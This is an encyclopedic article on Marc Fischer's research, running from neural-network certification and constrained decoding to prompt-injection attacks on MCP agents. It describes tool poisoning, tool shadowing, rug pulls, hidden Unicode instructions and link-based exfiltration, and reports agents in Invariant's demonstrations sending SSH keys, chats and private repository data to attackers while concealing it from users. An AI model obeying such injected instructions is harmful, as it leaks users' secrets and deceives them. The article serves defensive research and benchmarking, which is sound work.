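# Marc Fischer on the security of AI agents and the Model Context Protocol

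## From proofs about neural networks to the security of AI agents

Marc Fischer is a computer scientist who works on keeping AI systems within limits that people set. He earned his doctorate at ETH Zurich and co-founded Invariant Labs, a company that researched attacks on AI agents and built tools to defend against them. An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools, reading their results and deciding what to do next. Much of Invariant's best-known work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

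Fischer did nearly all of this work with others. His recurring collaborators were Luca Beurer-Kellner, Invariant's chief technology officer, and Martin Vechev, the professor who led the ETH lab where Fischer did his doctoral research.

### How an agent works, and how a stranger can steer it

Suppose someone asks an agent to read the morning's email and put the plumber's visit in the calendar. The agent's language model can only produce text and cannot open a mailbox itself, so the application around it supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a description. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In this case, the call searches the inbox for the plumber's name. The application runs the search and adds the result to everything the model has read so far. The model reads the longer text, finds that the plumber is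 coming on Thursday at nine, and writes a second call to add the visit to the calendar.

Under MCP, the mailbox and the calendar each sit behind an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent. The MCP client is the application that runs the agent and connects it to the servers, such as the code editor Cursor or Anthropic's chat program Claude Desktop. MCP is attractive because a developer writes a server once and every client can use it. Bühler, in *Why Security Matters*, a talk from the University of St. Gallen in February 2026, described MCP as the de facto standard for connecting agents to tools. SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026) reports usage data from Snyk, the security firm that now owns Invariant. Over half of the developers in that data had MCP servers installed, and one in 12 of those with servers had a critical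 security issue. These figures are better evidence that MCP is common than that it is dangerous, because Snyk released them while launching a product for this problem.

A stranger could then send the user an email containing a sentence meant for the model, asking it to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. This is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect here because it arrives in material the agent reads while working, without the attacker taking part in the conversation. The attack can work without any software malfunctioning, since the mail server returns the right emails and forwarding a document is something the user might want on another day. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence as one run of text, and it relies mostly on its training to treat them differently. That training makes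 the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

### ETH Zurich, Invariant Labs and Snyk

Fischer came to agent security from neural network certification, a field with stricter standards of success. Certification means proving that a network's answer cannot change under some stated kind of disturbance. The CSAuthors database entry *Marc Fischer* lists at least 33 papers between 2018 and 2025, a large share of them on certification. His thesis, *Extending Randomized Smoothing to New Application Domains*, dates from 2025. By then he was already running a company, Invariant Labs. In *ETH Spin-Off*, Fischer (2024) announced on 12 August 2024 that it was now an official spin-off of the university, built on the founding team's research there.

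The company was independent only briefly before Snyk bought it on 24 June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported that the price was undisclosed. In Snyk's announcement (2025), Fischer called agents "a powerful new class of software" and argued that they need more oversight and stronger guarantees than traditional approaches provide.

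Sources disagree about who held which post, though none disputes Fischer's. Invariant Labs listed him as chief executive, Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer, and Vechev and Florian Tramèr, both ETH professors, as advisors. Snyk described all four as leading the company, and *Florian Tramèr*, a page on the profile site Humantic AI, calls Tramèr a co-founder. Vechev's group, the SRI Lab, names Mislav Balunović as co-founder and chief technology officer. Balunović was an author on the early agent-security papers, so perhaps he held that post before Beurer-Kellner, but none of these sources gives dates.

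After the sale he co-wrote *CommandSans*, an October 2025 paper on removing injected instructions from what an agent reads. Meetup then listed him as "Marc Fischer (Snyk)" for a talk on 28 November 2025 about attacking and securing real-world agents. No later public record of him was found. Beurer-Kellner's own page lists three papers from 2026, all on agent security, and Fischer did not co-write any of them. That shows little, since people in companies often stop publishing.

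### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can change an image classifier's answer by altering a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Developers can train the classifier against known attacks, but a new attack may still work. Certification aims to prove that no alteration up to a stated size, whether from a known attack or a new one, will change the answer.

Randomized smoothing gets such a proof by voting. Take any classifier and an input image. Make many copies of the image, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, classify all of them, and return the class that wins the most votes. This procedure is itself a classifier, the smoothed one. Let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the probability that the original classifier gives the majority class on a noisy copy. Then the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to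 the image whose Euclidean length is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

This is because changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case over all classifiers, the majority class's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as d is below σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internals, so it works for networks far too large to analyse layer by layer.

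With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. On an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of up to about 0.64 to a single colour value. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, the guarantee covers about 0.0017 per value, less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. More noise increases this small radius but makes the classifier worse on clean images, a trade-off that the tutorial *Certified Defenses and Randomized Smoothing* treats as fundamental.

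The certificate is also statistical, because nobody can compute the true vote share exactly. Instead, p comes from a sample and holds with confidence 1 − α, where α is the accepted chance of error. If all 100 noisy copies agree, the best lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.933, and with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 0.75. If 100,000 copies all agreed, that limit would rise to about 1.9, but each image would take a thousand times as much computation.

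*GSmooth* (2022), a later paper in the same line, traces the method to Lecuyer and colleagues, who derived it from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. It credits the improved bound to Cohen and colleagues' *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Fischer extended the method to problems it did not originally fit. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), he, Maximilian Baader and Vechev put the noise on the angle of a rotation, or the distance of a shift, so that the certificate covers a range of angles. Rotating a digital image twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle, because software interpolates each time, and the proof must bound that error. *GSmooth* objected that the approach covers only simple transformations whose mathematics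 is easy to analyse.

The same three authors addressed segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image as road, pedestrian, sky and so on, in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). One direct approach treats each complete labelling as a single class, but then changing one pixel's label produces a different class, so a labelling rarely wins a majority. The other certifies each pixel separately, but the errors accumulate. Images in Cityscapes, the collection of street scenes used in the paper, measure 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or about 2.1 million pixels in total. If each pixel's test has a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, a single image could contain about 2,100 false certificates.

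Their algorithm, SegCertify, fixes a threshold τ in advance and tests, for each pixel, whether the majority class has a probability above τ. It abstains on pixels that fail the test, so a few uncertain pixels along the edge of a car do not prevent it from certifying the rest of the image. It then corrects for the number of tests. With τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone needs 25 unanimous noisy copies for 99.9% confidence, and dividing the permitted error among all 2.1 million pixels raises that only to 75. Every certified pixel gets the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) restates the resulting theorem that, with confidence 1 − α, no certified pixel changes its label under any perturbation within the radius.

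Two of Fischer's other projects from these years belong to the same programme. DL2 (2019) translates a logical rule about a network's behaviour into a penalty that is zero when the network satisfies the rule, so ordinary training can push the network towards satisfying it. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2022) reduces the computation needed for exact proofs by reusing parts of a proof across different inputs or disturbances.

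### Rules for what a language model may write

By late 2022 Fischer had begun to work on language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding procedure picks one. A developer who needs the answer to be a day of the week would normally ask for that in the prompt and check the reply afterwards. In *Prompting Is Programming*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2022) proposed LMQL, a query language in which the developer writes the requirement as a constraint and the software enforces it during decoding.

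Before the model chooses each token, the LMQL software checks whether adding each candidate to the text so far would still allow the finished text to satisfy the constraint. If a token would make a violation certain, the software sets its probability to zero so the model cannot pick it. When the output must be a weekday, for example, only tokens that begin the name of a day are allowed at the first step. Once the text reads "T", only continuations towards Tuesday or Thursday remain, and after a complete name the model can only stop. A text that must mention a price has not failed just because the price has yet to appear, so LMQL also tracks whether a constraint's current value can still change.

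Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported cost savings of 26% to 85% on pay-per-use models, with the same or better accuracy on several tasks. They compared against ordinary programs that request text in chunks and discard what they don't need, so the savings would be smaller against a more careful baseline. The project had attracted nearly 4,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub by May 2025. But Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no change to the code after June 2024, about two months before Invariant became a spin-off.

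Banning tokens can itself do damage, because tokens do not line up with the symbols of a formal grammar. In JSON, a data format in which models commonly write tool calls, a model may have learned to produce a closing quotation mark and the colon after it as one token. An enforcer that works through the grammar symbol by symbol will forbid that token because it covers two symbols. The model then has to produce the same characters in smaller tokens, a sequence that was rare in its training data, and its later choices get worse.

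DOMINO, which the same three authors published in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024), avoids this by working out in advance which whole tokens are valid at each position in the grammar, including tokens that span several symbols. A model that was going to write valid output can then use the same tokens it would have used without any constraint. The advance work also saves time during generation. Because a grammar makes much of the text predictable (a colon follows a field name in JSON, for example), DOMINO can also guess several tokens ahead and have the model confirm them in one pass. Snyk Labs (2025) mentions speedups over unconstrained decoding, and the paper reports that they are almost twofold in some cases, with virtually no slowdown in general. A third project, Prompt Sketching, has the model fill in several blanks in a template while taking the later parts of the template into account.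 The abstract on LMQL's research page presents this as a remedy for wordy, disconnected intermediate answers.

### What carries over to agents

The smoothing certificate would not carry over to an agent that reads email even if its radius were larger. It bounds the effect of small numerical changes, and adding a hostile sentence to an email is not a small numerical change. Researchers could represent words as vectors and certify that the agent behaves the same way throughout a region around a message. But a region wide enough to contain the stranger's request for a bank statement would very likely also contain a message from the plumber moving the visit to Friday, which the agent should act on. Users want an image classifier to give the same answer for nearby inputs, whereas an agent that reads email has to let the content change what it does.

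The approach behind LMQL and DOMINO transfers much better. In both, a person states a property and software outside the model enforces it, so the guarantee holds regardless of how the model behaves. In the plumber example, a client could restrict the recipient field of any outgoing email to the user's contacts. The model would then be unable to write the attacker's address there, however strongly the injected sentence influenced it.

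This helps only if someone has picked the right property. A tool call that sends the bank statement to a stranger can be valid JSON, so a constraint on format will let it through. The harm may also come from a combination of steps that are each harmless alone. The user may want the agent to read the statement and to send email, but not to put the statement's contents in an email. A constraint on a single piece of output cannot express that rule. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024), by Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer, therefore moved the rules from tokens to tool calls and the data passing between them, which is the idea behind Invariant's later policy language. The same year, Fischer helped build AgentDojo, a test environment that measures how often injected text succeeds against a working agent.

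The Meetup abstract for Fischer's November 2025 talk described extensive trial attacks on MCP systems and a framework for protecting them. MCP had given attackers a way to reach an agent before it reads any email. A client typically passes the servers' tool descriptions to the model before the agent has called any tools, and whoever writes a server writes those descriptions. Invariant named the attack that exploits this "tool poisoning".

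## Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer introduced the term "tool poisoning" in Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool description, the text a model uses to learn what a tool does and how to use it. The model receives the whole description, but clients typically showed the user only a simplified version, so an attacker could write a harmless first line for the user and add instructions for the model below it.

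Their example was a tool for adding two numbers that also accepted an unnecessary third argument, a free-text "side note". The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files on the user's computer and copy their contents into the side note, on the pretext that the tool would otherwise fail. One was the Cursor settings file that lists the user's MCP servers and often holds their credentials. The other was an SSH private key, which lets whoever holds it log in to remote machines as the user. Further instructions directed the model to keep quiet about the files and talk at length about the mathematics of addition.

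When Beurer-Kellner and Fischer ran Cursor with this tool, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the malicious server as part of the call. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call first, but its dialog showed a summarised tool name, and even the expanded view left out the full input, so the key never appeared on the screen. A careful user would have believed they were approving a sum. A dialog showing the full input would have exposed this theft, though Beurer-Kellner and Fischer pointed out that an attacker can also have the model encode the data to make it hard to recognise.

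Their second experiment used two servers. A trusted one provided a tool for sending email, and a malicious one provided another tool for adding numbers, whose description falsely said that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to the attacker's address. Cursor's agent then sent all emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The changed address appeared only in the arguments of the tool call, and the agent never mentioned it in the conversation.

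This is tool shadowing, in which one server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. It works because the model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together and may apply an instruction in one of them to any tool. The adding tool could steal the key only after the agent called it, but a shadowing attack can succeed while the agent calls only trusted tools, so the malicious server need not appear in the log the user sees.

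### The WhatsApp demonstrations

Some clients did ask the user to approve a tool during installation. A server can get around this with a rug pull, changing the tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer compared the rug pull to an old problem with the Python Package Index, a public library of code where attackers have uploaded packages and later added harmful code to them.

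Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) demonstrated an attack that combined a rug pull with shadowing. The agent was connected to a genuine server for reading and sending the user's WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's server that offered a fact of the day. The attacker's server supplied a harmless description when it first launched, and the user approved it. On the second launch, the server replaced that description with one containing false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. These rules instructed the agent to replace the recipient's number with the attacker's and attach the results of any earlier request for the user's chats. Clients did not notify users of the change. When the user next sent a message, the agent sent it to the attacker along with the chat history.

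The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, and the data left through WhatsApp, so running the malicious server in a sandbox, cut off from the user's files and network, would not have helped. Cursor's confirmation dialog showed the recipient and the message this time, but the recipient was a bare phone number, and a long run of spaces pushed the stolen text past the right edge of a box with no visible scroll bar, leaving only a greeting in view.

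Two days later they added a variant that needed no malicious server. The attacker only had to know the user's WhatsApp number and send a message, which reached the model when the agent listed the user's recent chats. The wording from the first attack failed, so they had to begin the message with characters imitating the end of a message record, so that the instructions that followed appeared to be outside any message. They likened this to early SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that a database mistakes for part of a command.

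The first attack leaked the whole chat history, or as much as the agent had loaded, while the message leaked the phone numbers of recent contacts. The injected texts requested different data, so the smaller leak doesn't show how much an attacker could get from a message alone. The message was also much easier to deliver, because the user didn't have to install anything.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer suggested two reasons why injection through a tool's output was harder. Developers train some models to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, and outputs may be less prominent in the text that the model reads. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued in *MCPTox* that outputs are more prominent, because they are usually the newest text the model has read. When they moved attack texts written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, the success rate on one small model, Qwen3-8b with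 reasoning on, was 0.1%, against 41.8% for texts written as descriptions. But the moved texts did not specify when the model should act, which a description has to do. Both teams found that an attack text works poorly outside the place it was written for, and neither result settles which place is more dangerous.

### MCP-Scan and the problem of later changes

In its April notice, Invariant proposed that clients show users the full tool descriptions, pin each server and its tools to the version the user approved, and put barriers between servers to control what data passes between them. The last proposal became part of Invariant's broader work on rules for agents.

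Showing users the full description offers limited protection, because it can contain instructions they cannot see. *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated an attack with Unicode tag characters, which a screen does not display but Claude could read. A description that looked clean in Claude Desktop made the model call a different tool from the one the user wanted. Some MCP scanners at the time also missed these characters.

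Pinning is one function of MCP-Scan, a scanner that Beurer-Kellner and Fischer released on 11 April in Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). MCP-Scan finds the servers listed in a client's configuration files, connects to them and retrieves their tool descriptions. It looks for descriptions that refer to another server's tools. It also looks for injected instructions, partly with local checks and partly by sending the tool names and descriptions to Invariant's models. It pins each tool by tracking its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Changing a single word changes the hash, so a later scan can detect an edit regardless of its wording. A changed hash doesn't show whether the edit is an attack or a corrected typing error, so someone still has to read the new text.

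In *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), which announced a rival product, the security firm Trail of Bits objected that such a scanner might catch a malicious server at installation but would miss an attack introduced by a later update. The objection is correct for a single scan. A second scan would detect the new description by its hash, but according to Invariant Labs' documentation, *MCP-Scan*, a scan runs only when the user starts it. If an update made the WhatsApp server malicious on Tuesday and the user next scanned on Friday, the scan would report the change three days after the chats began to leak.

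MCP-Scan's proxy mode was meant to run continuously in the background, monitoring traffic between the client and servers. It can block tool calls or responses that break a rule. Trail of Bits acknowledged that the proxy served a similar purpose to its own product and complained mainly that users had to start a separate process. The Trail of Bits product withholds any new or changed description from the model until a person approves it, which stops a rug pull from taking effect unseen. The firm conceded that people who face frequent updates will start approving them without reading, and recommended that security staff review the updates centrally.

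After buying Invariant, Snyk renamed the tool Agent Scan and extended it to skills, which are packaged instructions for agents. As of May 2026 it required a Snyk account, and companies could have it scan employees' machines at regular intervals. The published commands covered scanning and inspecting descriptions but no longer included a proxy. Scanning at intervals still leaves the gap that Trail of Bits described, but a shorter one than when users have to remember to scan. Scanning is also risky in itself, because the tool must run a local server's code to get its descriptions. Agent Scan asks for consent first. The project was still active on 26 August 2026, when Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to its code.

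### How often models obey

The notice showed that tool poisoning could work but gave no success rates. Wang and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China and Beihang University, built MCPTox to measure them. They took 353 genuine tools from 45 working MCP servers and wrote poisoned tools to place alongside them. Each test paired a poisoned tool with an ordinary user request. The paper reports 1,348 tests in total, although its counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.

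An attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning switched off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered an argument of a tool call the user wanted, like the redirected emails, succeeded most often, averaging 46.7%. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their best evidence is that switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32b raised its rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 61.8%, compared with 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

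MCPTox found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that refused these attacks most often, did so less than 3% of the time. Some websites credit this finding to Invariant, but MCPTox cites the April notice only for the attack itself. Many of the attacks that were not refused also failed. The researchers counted a refusal only when the model identified the instructions as suspicious, and when an attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed, the model had usually carried out the user's request as if the injected text were not there. The low refusal rate is therefore evidence that models rarely recognised the attack, but much weaker evidence of how often the attack succeeded.

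None of these models is current, so the rates are not estimates for the models of late 2026. The test also left out the client's defences, because the researchers put the poisoned description directly into the model's instructions and recorded which calls the model attempted. On the other hand, they wrote their attacks from templates and did not tune them against any particular model, whereas a determined attacker would.

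### Cases outside the laboratory

According to Wallarm, a security company, Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 publicly listed MCP servers in 2025 and found some form of tool poisoning in about 5.5%. Such a scan cannot establish who wrote the suspicious text it finds, why they wrote it, or whether any agent followed it.

A clearer case came in February 2026 with SANDWORM_MODE, malware discovered by the security firm Socket. Raj (2026) explained in *SANDWORM_MODE* that the attackers published packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, under names resembling those of popular packages, including one for Claude Code. SC Media reported that, on a developer's machine, the malware wrote an MCP server to a hidden folder and registered three tools with injected instructions in their descriptions. According to SecurityWeek, the malware targeted the clients Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and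 Windsurf, and sought secrets including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

This confirms that criminals have used tool poisoning. It doesn't show how well the technique worked, since it isn't known how many agents followed the instructions. The malware was already running on the machine and stealing credentials directly, so the poisoned server was an extra route to secrets. Unlike the victims in Invariant's scenarios, these victims didn't choose to install the server.

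In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described a rug pull against a company's finance agent and credited Invariant with first disclosing the techniques. In its scenario, a team approves an outside server for checking suppliers' bank details, and someone later changes the tool's description but not its name or visible summary. An analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier. The agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices, attaches a summary of them to its tool call and returns a normal-looking answer, while the server passes the summary to the attacker. Each step is within the agent's permissions, so the attack may never trigger an alarm. Microsoft reported that it had observed such techniques in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. But the post names no victim, gives no numbers and recommends Microsoft's own security products, so it is weaker evidence than the malware,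 which outside researchers analysed.

### A flaw in MCP or in the models

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer called tool poisoning a critical vulnerability in MCP and a "fundamental flaw" that the protocol, servers and clients all had to address. Trail of Bits agreed in *Jumping the line* (2025), arguing that the attack undermines the protocol's core security principles because a server can influence the model before the user has approved any call. Willison disagreed in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025). He argued that the weakness arises whenever a model with tools reads text from an untrusted source, regardless of the protocol.

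Willison has the better argument about why the model obeys. Embrace The Red got the same effect from a tool description in ChatGPT's AI Actions, which did not use MCP, and Invariant's own WhatsApp message worked without a malicious server. Rug pulls are different because a protocol can require clients to guard against them. Willison himself thought that clients could prevent them by showing the original description and alerting the user to any change, and this would work even if models never became better at resisting injected text. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), cites the WhatsApp demonstration and puts much of the blame on MCP's design, which it calls underspecified. It also warns that an approved server can often change what it does without fresh approval.

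The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, still contains little that would compel clients to close this gap. It uses a capitalised MUST for formal obligations and a capitalised SHOULD for recommendations. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), clients MUST distrust a tool's annotations unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels, such as one marking a tool as read-only, and are separate from the description field that Invariant poisoned. Clients SHOULD let a person refuse tool calls and SHOULD show the inputs before sending them. Showing the inputs would have exposed the stolen key in the first Cursor experiment. The Model Context Protocol overview states that applications must obtain consent before using any tool, but this "must" is in lower case and so has no formal force under the specification's convention. Willison had urged developers in April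 2025 to treat the SHOULDs as MUSTs.

The tools page also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and does not require clients to pin descriptions or ask for approval again. A server that supports change notifications SHOULD send them to subscribed clients, but an attacker's server can choose not to send them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that the list may no longer vary between connections. A server that follows this rule will offer a scanner the same tools as an agent with the same access rights, but an attacker's server can ignore the rule.

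In March, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote that annotations do not help a model resist injection, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use controls such as sandboxing or network restrictions. They also observed that most clients still trust any server that has been installed. Even pinning every description would not have stopped the WhatsApp message of 9 April, because the descriptions in that attack were all genuine.

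## Data leaks through trusted tools

On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak through GitHub's official MCP server, whose tools and descriptions were all genuine. Marco Milanta, a research engineer at the company, and Beurer-Kellner signed the post, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), but Fischer did not.

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which its owner can make public or private. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository and read its pull requests (proposed changes). An agent that uses GitHub's server acts with an access token from the owner, which often covers private repositories too.

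Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up an account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private ones for personal projects. Playing the attacker, they filed an issue on the game asking for information about the author, drawn from the author's other repositories, to be added to the README, the file that introduces a project. Playing the owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the attacker's issue, collected information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

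Invariant called this a toxic agent flow: a sequence of tool calls, triggered by injected text, that leads to harm.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner replied that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. A later experiment suggests that the prompts offer little protection even when users still see them. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous request among their ordinary ones. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automatic alternative to such prompts, but the refusal rate is so low that a fairer test would probably not change the conclusion.

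### Narrower permissions

A token limited to the game's repository would have prevented the leak, whatever the issue contained. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, but they argued that fixed token permissions "often impose rigid constraints" on what an agent can do. A developer may want help with a private project in the morning and with public issues in the afternoon. A token that covers both repositories can't limit the agent to one per session. The developer could switch between two tokens, but that is less convenient, and they might forget to do it.

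The objection is right about the demonstration, because reviewing the game's issues didn't require access to anything private. The reply matters for agents whose work involves both public and private material. For such agents, Invariant proposed rules that software checks at runtime.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also argued that GitHub could not fix the problem alone by changing its server. GitHub has since added several protections that cover only part of the problem. In August 2025, it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials such as access keys, and blocking any call that contains one unless the user overrides the block. GitHub warned that this does not stop leaks of other data, so the salary and the plan to move would still have leaked. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues before the model reads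 them, but this would not have stopped the attack either, because the text of the attacker's issue was visible.

The December release also included Lockdown mode, an optional setting that hides material in public repositories written by people without push access (permission to change the code). It would probably have kept the attacker's issue from the agent. But DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* had called an earlier proposal for such a filter crude because it would hide many useful contributions. The setting is therefore poorly suited to the kind of task in the demonstration, and under GitHub's own guidance for automated workflows, developers can turn it off for tasks such as sorting issues from all users if the workflow has other safety controls.

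Lockdown mode also had a bug. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026), a server handling several users could use the first user's credentials to check which contributors to trust, and the protection could fail completely once that user's token expired. Version 1.1.2 fixes this.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison had worried that users would create this danger by combining several servers. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, he observed that GitHub's server had all the ingredients in one package. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) listed these ingredients, which he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out. If a developer reliably removes any one of them, this kind of theft becomes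 impossible, even if the model obeys every injected instruction.

The rule covers only leaks. An attacker who injects an instruction to delete every appointment in a calendar needs neither private data nor a way to send it anywhere.

Willison thought the ability to send data out was usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests, though it acknowledged that the setting makes the product less useful. But it is hard to find every way data can get out. Claude's chat application had a tool for reading web pages, which could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared as links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by choosing which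 links to follow. The site's owner could then read the name in the visit log. Willison reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links found on fetched pages.

### Toxic flow analysis

On 29 July 2025, Beurer-Kellner, Milanta and Fischer proposed a way to find such combinations before an attacker does. Invariant Labs (2025) called it toxic flow analysis and released a preview in MCP-Scan. The software builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It then labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out. Finally, it looks for sequences that would cause a security violation and scores each one.

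An agent with these three tools can leak sensitive data. The first reads public issues, which strangers can write. The second reads a private repository, which holds the sensitive data. The third opens a pull request on a public repository, where anyone can see it. Removing any one of the tools makes the leak impossible.

If the agent uses each tool once, only two of the six possible orders can leak the data, because the pull request must come last. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent read the issue first, and the injected text made it fetch the private data. But the agent may already have read the private repository for another task the owner gave it. The injected text then only has to trigger the pull request, and a defence that watches for suspicious reads of private data will miss the leak.

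Beurer-Kellner, Milanta and Fischer argued that a proper security analysis has to consider every combination of tools, because an agent may use any of them together. A set of n tools has 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 tools have 1,048,576. Two of the tool groups in GitHub's server contain 27 tools in total, which gives more than 134 million subsets. If order also counts, an agent that uses each of 20 tools at most once has about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences, and real agents can also repeat calls.

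Nobody could test all of these by running the agent, but labels make the search much smaller. To find a possible leak, the software looks for one tool that brings in untrusted text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. With 20 tools there are at most 20³, or 8,000, ways to fill these roles, even if one tool can fill several of them. The announcement does not explain how Invariant's software searches the graph or calculates its scores.

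The labels may also be wrong. In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) examined the GitHub attack and pointed out that a single tool can read files from both public and private repositories, so the right label depends on which repository the agent opens. Ntousakis suggested splitting the tool in two or having it report how confidential each result is. The thesis's defence relies on people labelling the tools by hand, which Ntousakis considered its main limitation. Invariant's analysis can also use records of what an agent does while running, which might settle some of these cases. But Claude's page-reading tool would have been hard to label correctly before Paul's attack, since it seemed only to bring text in.

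The analysis can also produce warnings that users cannot act on. An email assistant has the whole trifecta because it reads private messages, receives text from strangers and sends replies. A warning about it would be correct, but the owner could not remove a tool without leaving the assistant unable to do its job. The analysis shows only that a dangerous path exists, not how likely a model is to follow it. If most useful agents produce warnings, users will learn to ignore them unless the scores identify the serious ones.

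It is unknown how well the scores do this. The announcement includes no false-alarm rate or test against known attacks, and there appears to be no later published evaluation. The consultancy Thoughtworks placed the method in the "Assess" category of its November 2025 technology survey, describing it in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) as promising but "still in its early stages".

### AgentDojo

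Before MCP existed, Fischer and his co-authors had already measured how often models follow injected instructions by running them. Their test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates four settings: an office with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. It includes 97 tasks that a user might set, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Pairing each user task with each attacker's goal in the same setting gives 629 security tests.

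In each test, the agent works on the user's task and comes across the attacker's text in an email, a web page or other tool output. The agent's actions change the simulated accounts, so an ordinary program can check afterwards whether the bill was paid and whether the code left the mailbox. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

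AgentDojo produces three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security tests in which it carries out the attacker's goal. All three are necessary because an agent that does nothing would never carry out an attack. Command R+, a model from Cohere, carried out the attacker's goal in under 1% of tests, but it completed only 25% of its ordinary tasks.

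The 2024 results are now dated. GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack and 50% under attack, and the attacker succeeded in 47.7% of tests. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 78%, 51% and 33.9%. The paper's introduction gives the attacker's success rate against the best agents as below 25%, but the full results contradict this. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task too. Claude 3 Opus was an exception. It completed 67% of tasks without an attack, and the attacker succeeded in only 11.3% of tests.

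An attack's success depended heavily on its wording. The strongest attack was disguised as a message from the user asking the model to do another job first. Using the wrong name for the model or the user roughly halved its success rate. Three simpler wordings each succeeded against GPT-4o in less than 6% of tests.

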